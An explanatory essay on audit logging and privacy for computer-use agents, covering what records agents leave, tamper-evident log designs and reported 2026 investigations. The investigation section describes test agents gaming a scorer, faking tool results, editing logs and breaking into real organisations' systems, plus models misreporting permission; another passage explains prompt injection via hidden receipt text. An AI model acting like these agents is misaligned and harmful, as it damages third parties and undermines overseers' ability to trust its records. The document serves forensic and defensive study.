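# Audit logs for computer-use agents and the privacy of the machine's owner

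## What a computer-use agent records, and who might read it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Often it can also open files and run commands. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such agents, and some people run OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on their own machines. These agents can send messages, fill in forms and delete files while nobody is watching. When something goes wrong, someone needs an audit log to work out what the agent did. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, in a form that another person can check.

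A computer-use agent finds its way around by taking pictures of the screen, so a log detailed enough to explain its actions tends to contain whatever else was on the screen. A log that lets someone check the agent can therefore also let them watch the people at the machine. The owner is the person or organisation the machine belongs to, and the user is the person who works at it. They may be the same person.

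### How the agent works

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers, describes the cycle. The user types a task, and software on the user's side sends it to the model, which normally runs on the servers of the company that operates it (the provider). The model replies with a request, such as one for a screenshot, and the software takes the screenshot and sends it back. The model uses the image to choose the next action, perhaps a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down. The software performs the click and reports back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting anything more or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

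Every action the model takes on the machine goes through the software between them, which makes that software the obvious place to write a log. Each screenshot also has to leave the machine to reach the model, unless the model runs there too.

One round can include several actions. Anthropic's manual lists 17 actions the model can choose from, such as clicking, dragging, typing, scrolling and zooming in on part of the screen, and the model can request several together. OpenAI's equivalent lists nine, with a screenshot after each batch. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends that the model write a short script for the software to run, so that a single request can contain loops and conditions and fill in a whole form. The log then contains a script, and whoever reads it has to work out what the script did given what was on the screen at the time.

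### An expense claim

A user asks the agent on a laptop to file an expense claim for a hotel stay. The receipt shows €140. A bank statement open in another window shows a charge of €164 from the same hotel, because the user put a private dinner on the same card. While the agent is filling in the form, a message from a friend about the friend's illness pops up on the screen. The agent files the claim for €164 instead of €140.

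Nobody can tell from the expense claim alone how the wrong amount got there. The agent may have copied it from the bank statement, someone may have planted an instruction in the receipt, or the user may have typed over the right amount before submitting the form. Telling the agent's actions from the user's is called attribution, and it is hard partly because both may be active at once. On recent Macs, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent works in background windows while the user does something else. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to the company's Codex agent on the Mac, warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks as coming from the user's own account. The expense site's records would therefore probably name the user, whoever entered the amount.

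The bank statement is among the most private things on the screen, but it is also the most likely explanation of the error. Removing private information from the log would therefore remove that evidence too.

If the laptop belongs to the user, the employer receives the claim but has no control over the machine. If it belongs to the employer, the bank statement and the friend's news are on a machine where the employer's administrators can decide what the operating system logs, install monitoring software and copy the disk.

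### The records it leaves

*FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, points out that an agent's work can leave traces on the user's device, on a server or on both. The operating system and the network add further traces.

Windows keeps its own event logs on the machine's disk. They record logons, failed passwords and changes of privilege, which show which account was active at a given time. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) describes them as valuable for this purpose but notes that an intruder can clear them. The Security log, a file named Security.evtx in the Windows system folder, can also record every program that starts, but *EventID 4688*, a reference page on that event, lists the setting as off by default. A further setting adds the full command line, which Microsoft says is then logged in plain text. Even with both settings on, the logs would show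 little about the expense claim beyond the fact that the user's account was logged in and a browser started at some point. They may not record clicks on a form in an open browser, because those clicks need not start a new program.

*AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool, describes the limits of two kinds of monitoring. Tools that record a program's calls to the operating system show thoroughly what it does to the machine, but can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. Tools that trace the agent's own steps don't capture what happens outside its process.

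The second sort of record, an action list, gives the time of each step, the action, its arguments and the result. The agent's software usually writes it to a location the developer chooses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a design for such a list that stores the action the model proposed, any human approval and what changed. The design leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning text varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

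That design suits an agent that calls named tools, because an entry such as "submit claim, amount 164" is clear on its own. A screen agent's entry may be a click at (512, 742), and without a screenshot nobody can tell what was at that point. The software's reply can be just "OK", which confirms only that the agent clicked. Typed text is the exception, since the list would include "164.00" in plain text, along with any password the agent typed.

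A transcript is the full text of a session. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) gives the best account of one. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each thing they had the agent do, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The file that held the most information was the session transcript, in a hidden folder of the user's home directory. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies, each tool call with its result, and whatever reasoning the provider sends. Some of this never appears in the chat window. Deleting a session only renames the file. OpenClaw also writes separate runtime logs, which an examiner could check the transcript against, but each time it starts, it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old.

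The reasoning in a transcript is weaker evidence than its fluent prose suggests. Gruber and Hilgert report that for current Claude and Gemini models, the provider returns a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version of the original. In computer use, Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers switch the summaries on. Studies that Gruber and Hilgert cite also found that models' written reasoning often leaves out the cues that shaped their answers. A transcript line such as "the hotel total is 164" would therefore be a good lead on where the figure came from, but not proof. Even a complete transcript can't establish the outcome, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) states this limit for its own log format. Only the employer's finance system can confirm whether it accepted the €164.

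Transcripts can contain secrets, such as a password that a command prints. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves its transcripts in plain text under the user's home folder, and Anthropic says that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Unless someone sets a limit, however, it keeps indefinitely those from sessions in the Claude desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

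Screenshots in sequence make a session replay, which would show the receipt, the form and the bank statement, and also the friend's message if the software took a picture during the few seconds it was up. Anthropic's Cowork guide tells users that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the apps they have allowed, including private information "belonging to you or others". There are usually two copies. Whoever runs the agent's software holds one and can keep it for as long as they like. OpenAI notes that screenshots a developer saves on the host machine stay there until somebody removes them. The provider may hold the other copy. For business customers, Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* gives a default of deletion within 30 days. OpenAI cautions developers that telling its service not to store a response does not end every form of retention, and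 that a company renting out the browser or desktop the agent works in will have its own data policy.

Network logs are stored on the machine, on a router or on a company firewall. They show when the laptop contacted the provider and the expense site and how much data passed, but seldom the content. In a study of Microsoft's AutoGen agent framework, summarised by Gruber and Hilgert, Walker and colleagues captured the traffic to OpenAI's servers and found the messages encrypted. They did not try to decrypt them. An employer can read the content of traffic from its own laptops by installing a certificate on them that lets its firewall decrypt it.

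Finally, many agents keep memory files, which are notes that carry over from one task to the next. OpenClaw's are plain text files in its folder: a daily log, a file of curated facts, and a profile of the user that includes time zone, current projects and preferences. Claude Code's 30-day clean-up does not delete its memory notes. In Cowork's cloud memory, Anthropic does not save health information unless the user turns that on, and never saves financial account numbers. So an agent's memory may well contain nothing about the friend's illness while a screenshot of the message is stored in another folder.

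### How much there is to store

An agent that needs 40 steps per task and carries out 20 tasks a day takes 800 steps a day. The file sizes in the table are assumptions. A sample click in Anthropic's manual has fewer than 150 characters, so 500 bytes per logged action leaves ample room for a time, a session number and a result. The table assumes one screenshot per step at 1280 by 720 pixels, a size the manual recommends, and allows 100 kilobytes for a compressed JPEG or 500 for a PNG, which preserves every pixel. A screenshot of a plain form will be smaller, and one of a photograph will be larger.

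| Record | Assumed size | One task | One day | 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entry | 500 bytes | 20 KB | 0.4 MB | 100 MB |
| Screenshot, JPEG | 100 KB | 4 MB | 80 MB | 20 GB |
| Screenshot, PNG | 500 KB | 20 MB | 400 MB | 100 GB |

Screenshots therefore take up 200 to 1,000 times as much space as action entries. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported having 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts on disk, slightly less than one day of PNG screenshots would take up under these assumptions.

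Even 100 GB fits on an ordinary laptop, so storage costs will not stop anyone from keeping everything. A year's archive holds 200,000 pictures, which would take a person more than 55 hours to view at one second each. Anyone who wants to use such an archive will therefore have software extract the text and make it searchable. Finding every mention of an illness will then take no longer than finding the expense claim.

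### Who wants to read it, and whose data it holds

The user has the most obvious reason to read the log. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people who had used or considered using OpenClaw and similar agents. Participants were often unsure whether they could tell what an agent had changed, and they wanted a record afterwards as well as warnings beforehand. One wanted a summary of what was still on the machine more than a history of what had happened. The sample is small, and the interviews were part of a project to design a tool that would meet these wishes. Still, the findings fit the expense claim reasonably well, where a user who finds €164 on the form will want to know where it came from.

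The employer wants to know whether to pay, and perhaps whether the user was cheating. If the matter goes to an investigator or a court, the log could be the user's best defence, because the form alone can't show whether the agent made a mistake or the user lied about the extra €24. Who holds the log then matters, because the employer may suspect the user of editing a log kept on the user's own laptop. If the log is on the employer's laptop, the user may suspect the employer of editing it, and may be unable to get a copy.

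The provider also has its own reasons for keeping records. Anthropic says it retains screenshots to help enforce its usage policy, that is, to catch customers who use the agent in forbidden ways. The same store holds the bank statement of the user who files an expense claim, even though that user has nothing to do with enforcement.

Thieves may also read an agent's records. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hudson Rock, a security company, had found malware that copied an OpenClaw user's agent configuration, access token, private signing key and memory files. The malware collected sensitive file types and folders with certain names, and it took the agent's folder along with them even though it had no feature aimed at OpenClaw. Hudson Rock inferred that the memory files probably held daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar events.

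Much of the data in these records is about bystanders, people with no part in the task, such as the friend and anyone who appears on the bank statement as the sender or recipient of a payment. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "incidental visual privacy exposure". In their example, a phone agent has to send a beach photo to Bob, and its screenshots also capture recent contacts, previews of other people's messages and unrelated pictures. Blanking out names does not help much, because faces, photographs and the general look of an app also reveal a lot. In a test with 28 tasks seeded with private details, raw screenshots scored 0.766 on their scale of leakage, and a method that protected only text still scored 0.752. The friend has not agreed to any of this and probably does not know that the agent exists, so cannot ask anyone to delete the picture.

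### Some terms from computer security

Proposals for making agent logs trustworthy, or private, draw on a small stock of tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing €164 to €140 in a log entry gives a completely different one. Nobody can compute the file from its fingerprint, but this protects short entries only weakly, because a reader can hash every amount from €0.01 to €1,000 and look for the match.

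A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The check doesn't show whether the text is true or whether the right person holds the private key. The thief in Hudson Rock's case took a private key and could then have signed messages as the victim's device.

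Who can read an encrypted log depends on who has the encryption key, the secret that makes the scrambled data readable again. Encrypting the whole disk protects the data on a laptop left on a train. It does little against malware that runs while the user is logged in, because the system then decrypts files for any program with the user's permissions.

A security chip, or TPM (Trusted Platform Module), stores keys and uses them internally, so software can request a signature but cannot copy the key. Malware on the machine may still be able to request signatures on false log entries. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of memory that the rest of the system, including its administrator, is not supposed to be able to read. This protection could matter on an employer's laptop, where the administrator can otherwise read nearly everything, though researchers have broken enclaves. An enclave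 can also give an outside party evidence of which program is running inside it.

Dartmouth's guidance for staff and students, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, describes prompt injection, an attack on the model in which someone hides instructions in emails, documents or websites. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic trains its models to resist these attacks and runs classifiers over screenshots to flag suspicious text, but it still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data. An attacker could, for example, add a line of tiny print at the foot of the hotel receipt instructing the model to enter €164. The action list would look the same as after an honest mistake, so an investigator would need the receipt, or a screenshot sharp enough to read the small print, to tell the two apart.

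## What investigators needed after the 2026 agent break-ins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated how agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. The investigators had fuller records than anyone is likely to keep of an agent filing an expense claim, but they still could not answer some questions. The two companies and a testing partner ran the machines, and no user was working at them.

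### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages, and many of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

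METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack.

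Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewing model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

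Investigators could check the transcripts against the messages on the board, and doing so exposed a large gap in the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR tried to trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because they mentioned the board's address. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and they believe they found the agent behind six more. Most transcripts still lacked a little activity, partly because the agents' containers (the sealed-off environments they worked in) sometimes reset and wiped recent history.

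Attribution took a lot of work partly because the agents had no reliable identities. Until early July, according to OpenAI's technical report, many test runs shared one login to the package store, so investigators could not tell from the login which agent had acted. On the later board the agents made up their own names. On 13 July some of them began signing messages with private keys so that other agents could tell who had written them, and METR found 429 signed messages from that day.

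The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times as a check but told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators estimated the others from moments when an agent saw the time, such as in the output of a date command. The median error in their main test was 12 seconds, but an estimate could be hours off where an agent rarely saw the time.

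OpenAI's prompt told the agents to use only the specified weakness. Much of their later direction came from other agents, which the prompts alone would not have revealed. One coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had at some point taken work that originated with it.

The agents' reasoning text was most useful for establishing their motives. In July the news site The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first disclosure, described a break-in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR had a model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and for around 60 that was the main motive. Roughly 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check the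 sorting in detail, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But I doubt anyone could have told the two motives apart by looking only at the agents' actions, since an agent with either motive might download the same private dataset.

The agents expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to falsify them, though the scorer never read them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls with faked results. In one, the command should have printed "REAL" but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. Some agents also edited or deleted log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them. When agents reasoned about tampering, their target was the scorer, and the investigators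 found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. It thinks agents probably did not alter the board, but they had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the package store before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope excluded everything after 13 July.

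OpenAI responded slowly despite having good records. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI detected the activity behind the July break-in on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

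OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three break-ins, and an assessment that Anthropic published in September adds a fourth. All four happened in exercises where Claude had to find a secret on a fictional organisation's system. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models got into real systems. One model attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and another published a malicious package in a public software library.

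Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs but missed the fourth break-in because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as serious. The fourth break-in happened in January and was discovered in August, so a 30-day deletion rule like Claude Code's default would have destroyed the transcript long before anyone looked for it. Investigators could not have relied on the victims' own monitoring instead. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

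Anthropic changed its account of motive between the two reports. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. In September it withdrew the claim about Claude's belief because that claim had relied on Claude's own statements. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of the results.

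The researchers also changed what the model had just read at points in the transcript, then restarted it from there. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but did not clearly change its actions. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It is still unclear whether the model actually held the belief it stated.

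These tests need the model itself and an exact copy of what it had read. They can also correct the impression given by a single transcript. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, which the July report counted in its favour. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

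Questioning a model afterwards is less reliable. When asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, Claude Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

Reasoning text can also mislead whoever reads the log. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged around 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. But the reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not mentioned the harm. An investigator therefore has reason to read the actions first without the reasoning, and then again with it.

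Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents and could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It was investigating its own models, but it has signed an agreement for METR to examine the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Which record answers which question

The two investigations suggest the following match between questions and records. The last column applies it to an agent that works through a screen.

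| Question | Record that helped in 2026 | What a screen agent's log would need |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results, ideally with exact times | Timed action list, with a screenshot to show what each click hit |
| Which agent did it? | Transcripts matched to messages on the board | A session number on each action, and a mark that separates agent input from user input |
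| Who gave the instruction? | The prompt and the messages from other agents | The user's request and any text on screen that the agent may have followed |
| What did the agent see? | Full tool results | Screenshots |
| Why did it act? | Reasoning text, tested by rerunning the model | Reasoning text, if the provider supplies it, and the screenshots to test it against |
| What did it change? | Tool results and the affected organisation's own records | The records of the website or program that received the action |

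Only the question of motive depends on reasoning text. Screen content matters for four of the six questions, because a screen agent's instructions, evidence and targets can all appear on screen. On the question of what changed, even METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack.

Published proposals for agent logs differ most over whether to include the agent's reasoning. A log built to the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, which leaves reasoning out, could have shown most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not that most of them were targeting the scorer. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace incidents to the system, its context or the agent's misunderstandings. They want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. The 2026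 cases support giving investigators access to the system, since Anthropic could rerun its models but METR could not rerun the main model in its case.

### From the laboratory to a laptop

Some of these difficulties would disappear on a private laptop. Filing an expense claim takes one agent perhaps 40 steps, which a person can read in a few minutes. Nobody would need to trace messages among a thousand agents or trust another model to summarise them.

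Other difficulties would be worse. The test agents worked largely through typed commands, so the text of a result often recorded everything the agent had seen. Text seldom captures everything a screen agent sees. The provider may also have withdrawn the agent's model version by the time anyone wants to rerun it. And an agent with command access could edit a transcript like OpenClaw's, much as the test agents edited the logs in their containers.

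Searching private laptops would also raise greater privacy concerns. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it held them all, and most came from tests and training. The same search across private laptops would require a central copy of what people had on their screens. Even the test transcripts contained bystanders' data, because Opus 4.7 had downloaded the real company's user records. If the records are kept, investigators can see far more than the public does. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. METR's staff read unredacted transcripts, but for commercial reasons OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning.

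The action list would show whether the agent typed "164.00" for the €164 claim. If it typed "140.00", somebody or something changed the amount later, and the user is the obvious person to ask. A screenshot of the form would confirm which field the agent filled in.

An investigator would find it harder to establish why the agent chose €164. To test whether the figure came from the bank statement, the investigator could do as Anthropic did and give the same model the same screenshots with the statement masked. If the model then entered €140 nearly every time, the statement would be the likely cause. This test requires the picture of the bank statement but not the friend's message about an illness, which would not help answer any of the six questions.

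That is easy to see afterwards, but software has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what went wrong. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed about 70% of the activity, even though the people choosing them already knew which attack they were looking for. A log that keeps only what looks relevant could therefore lose the bank statement as easily as the friend's message.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. By that standard, an error of only €24 hardly justifies keeping an archive of the user's screen. The action list and one picture of the completed form would usually show who entered the amount, and the employer could correct the payment from the receipt without learning why the agent got it wrong.

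## How a log can show that it has been altered

When some of OpenAI's test agents tampered with their log files, the investigators could still rely on transcripts that a separate mechanism had recorded. An ordinary laptop rarely has a second copy of the log, and the only copy is easy to change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the agents it examined, OpenClaw and similar open-source ones, keep their log in a plain-text JSON file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper also tested attacks on four of the agents, with up to three attempts each. On three of them, an attacker who could only exchange chat messages with the agent was able to tamper with its log. One of the three was NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container to make it safer. The attack failed on the fourth, Nanobot, which was tested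 with a sandbox that is off by default.

File permissions help a little. Linux can mark a file so that programs can add lines but not change old ones. An administrator can remove the mark, though, and in a dispute over a laptop the administrator may be one of the parties. The usual alternative is a tamper-evident log, which lets other people detect a change afterwards. Microsoft's principles for agents on Windows call for one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the American standards institute NIST, asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", but it invites answers and doesn't offer one. Software can't realistically make a log tamper-proof on a machine whose owner can wipe the disk. The project the paper proposes would start with agents inside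 companies and might later extend to individuals' agents.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value such as zero.

Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is too long to work out by hand. A toy rule with no security shows the same mechanism. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds a number that stands for the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the log of the expense claim has four entries, and the number for typing an amount is the amount itself. If the first fingerprint is 101 and the second entry's number is 164, the sum is 101 × 31 + 164 = 3,295. Dividing that by 997 leaves a remainder of 304, which is the second fingerprint.

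| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if 164 becomes 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the receipt | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2. Agent types the amount | 164 | 304 | 280 |
| 3. Agent clicks Submit | 301 | 752 | 8 |
| 4. Site confirms the claim | 401 | 782 | 649 |

Suppose someone at the employer changes the amount in entry 2 to €140. The log would make it look as if the agent got it right and the user inflated the claim. If the editor changes nothing else, an auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 280 where the log has 304. Correcting 304 to 280 moves the mismatch to entry 3, and correcting that one moves it to entry 4. Once the editor has replaced all three fingerprints, the chain is consistent again, and an auditor can't detect the change by recomputing them.

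Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Without entries 3 and 4, the fingerprints 101 and 304 are still correct, and the log appears to describe an agent that typed an amount and stopped.

Both tricks also work against SHA-256, because anyone can compute it without a secret. An ordinary laptop could recompute the fingerprints for a year's 200,000 entries in about a second. SHA-256 does prevent a subtler fraud, in which the editor replaces an entry with a different one that has the same fingerprint, so the rest of the chain doesn't have to change. This is easy under the toy rule, where 1,161 gives the same result as 164.

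To catch a rewritten or shortened chain, someone outside has to hold the latest fingerprint, which is called anchoring. If an outside party received 782 on the day of the claim, neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 649, nor the shortened one, which ends in 304, will match. The outside party could be a time-stamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the time, or a public log or a blockchain. The user could also email the number to the employer that evening.

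*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring agent records to a blockchain, but claims only that this shows a record existed in its current form when it was anchored. Anchoring does not protect entries written since the last anchor. An append-only log that stays within the operator's own systems still requires everyone else to trust the operator.

### Replacing and erasing keys

An intruder who takes over the machine between two anchors could rewrite every entry since the earlier one. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called forward integrity, which a log has if an intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in, including those made since the last anchor.

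The recorder gives each entry a tag, known as a message authentication code, which it computes from the entry and a secret key. After each entry it replaces the key with the key's own hash, K_{i+1} = H(K_i), and erases the old one. An auditor who kept a copy of the first key can compute all the others in order and check every tag. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only K_4. To change entry 2 without detection, the intruder would need K_2, and recovering it would mean reversing the hash function twice. The intruder can still forge entry 4 and everything after it.

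Detecting deletion takes more care. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a truncation attack on systems that store their tags unencrypted, in which the intruder deletes the recent entries and replaces the current tag with an older one. The paper's own logger for Linux, Nitro, keeps a running tag in memory for each processor core's entries and encrypts the copies it saves to disk. To pass off a shortened log, the intruder would need an earlier value of a running tag, but Nitro has already overwritten the secrets that would decrypt the saved copy.

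Nitro, a tamper-evident logger, records programs' calls to the operating system, which are much more frequent than an agent's clicks. In stress tests, an earlier logger of this kind, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data because it could not keep up, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. Either logger could easily keep up with an agent that takes 800 steps a day. The losses matter to an owner who also wants to record every call the agent's programs make to the operating system.

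Anyone who holds the first key can both check and forge any entry. An employer with that key could confirm that a thief had not altered the log, but it could not prove to the user that its own staff had not. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the auditor needs only the public key to check entries. The laptop then has to replace and erase its private keys in the same way, or an intruder can sign false versions of earlier entries.

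### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To prove that a single entry belongs to a chain, the user also has to hand over every entry after it. For entry 2 in a chain ending in 782, that means entries 3 and 4. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the user prove one entry without handing over the later ones.

The recorder hashes each of the four entries to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes them in pairs, p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d), and hashes the two results to get the root, H(p ‖ q). Suppose somebody anchored the root. The user gives the finance department entry 2 together with a and q. The department hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a to get p, combines p with q, and compares the result with the anchored root. This lets it check the amount the agent typed while seeing only hashes of everything else.

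Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

These techniques are not new. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and their use on untrusted machines to Schneier and Kelsey. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees at internet scale.

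### The Agent Flight Recorder

The *Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these parts for agents. Each event contains the proposed action, the approval and the effects, along with the policy checks, the command that actually ran, the sources the agent had consulted, the software versions and, where several agents work together, who delegated the task. The recorder writes the event in a format that allows only one byte sequence for the same content, because JSON allows the same number to be written in several ways, each of which would have a different fingerprint.

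It then splits the event in two. The payload holds the content, such as the amount, and the recorder can encrypt it and store it separately. The event record is short and unencrypted, and contains a sequence number, the payload's hash, the previous record's hash, the tool's name and the time. The chain and the tree use only these records. A screenshot could stay among the encrypted files, with only its 32-byte hash in the event record.

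In the main configuration, every 100 events form an epoch with its own Merkle tree. The recorder combines the root of epoch t, M_t, with the previous epoch's value, R_{t−1}, to compute R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}). It sends R_t to a public blockchain with a link to the previous epoch. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next one points to a root that nobody can produce.

The assumed adversary takes over the machine at some point and then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or keeps two versions of the log to show to different people. This last attack is called a fork, and an employer might use it to show a court one version and the user another. The design is meant to protect only entries written before the takeover, and only if something remains out of the adversary's reach, such as the anchors or an earlier copy of the log on another machine.

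The developers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often their verifier noticed.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Checking the chain did not reveal the change to the last entry, because there was no later entry to compare it with. Checking the Merkle tree did, because the recorder had already stored the entry's hash when it closed the epoch.

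The first two columns describe a careless adversary, who does not recompute the later fingerprints after changing the log. If the adversary had recomputed them, the chain would not have revealed a change at any position. The adversary could also have rebuilt the Merkle roots while they were only on the same machine. Detecting a careful adversary therefore depends almost entirely on the anchors or an outside copy.

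Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain JSON log. At the end of each epoch, the recorder took up to about 30 milliseconds to build the tree and sign the anchor, too short a delay for anyone to notice. For 100,000 events, the developers project anchoring fees of $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

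At the cheaper rate, anchoring the log of the agent that takes 800 steps a day would cost about $4.60 a year if done every 100 steps. The agent completes 100 steps an hour over an eight-hour day, so whoever controls the laptop would have up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. Anchoring after every 40-step task would shorten that to about 24 minutes and raise the cost to about $11.50 a year.

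Anchoring more often also reveals more about the user. Each anchor publishes a time and the sender's address on the blockchain, so anyone who learns which address belongs to the user can see when the agent finished a task and roughly when the user was at work. Anchoring at fixed times, whether or not the agent has done anything, would reveal much less.

An employer and an employee probably don't need a blockchain. The developers recommend one for parties who have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party, and acknowledge that a time-stamping service may otherwise be cheaper and simpler. They did not test their system against such a service. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, reports on a simpler tool, an open-source audit trail, also hash-chained, that an AI vendor runs and its customers can verify.

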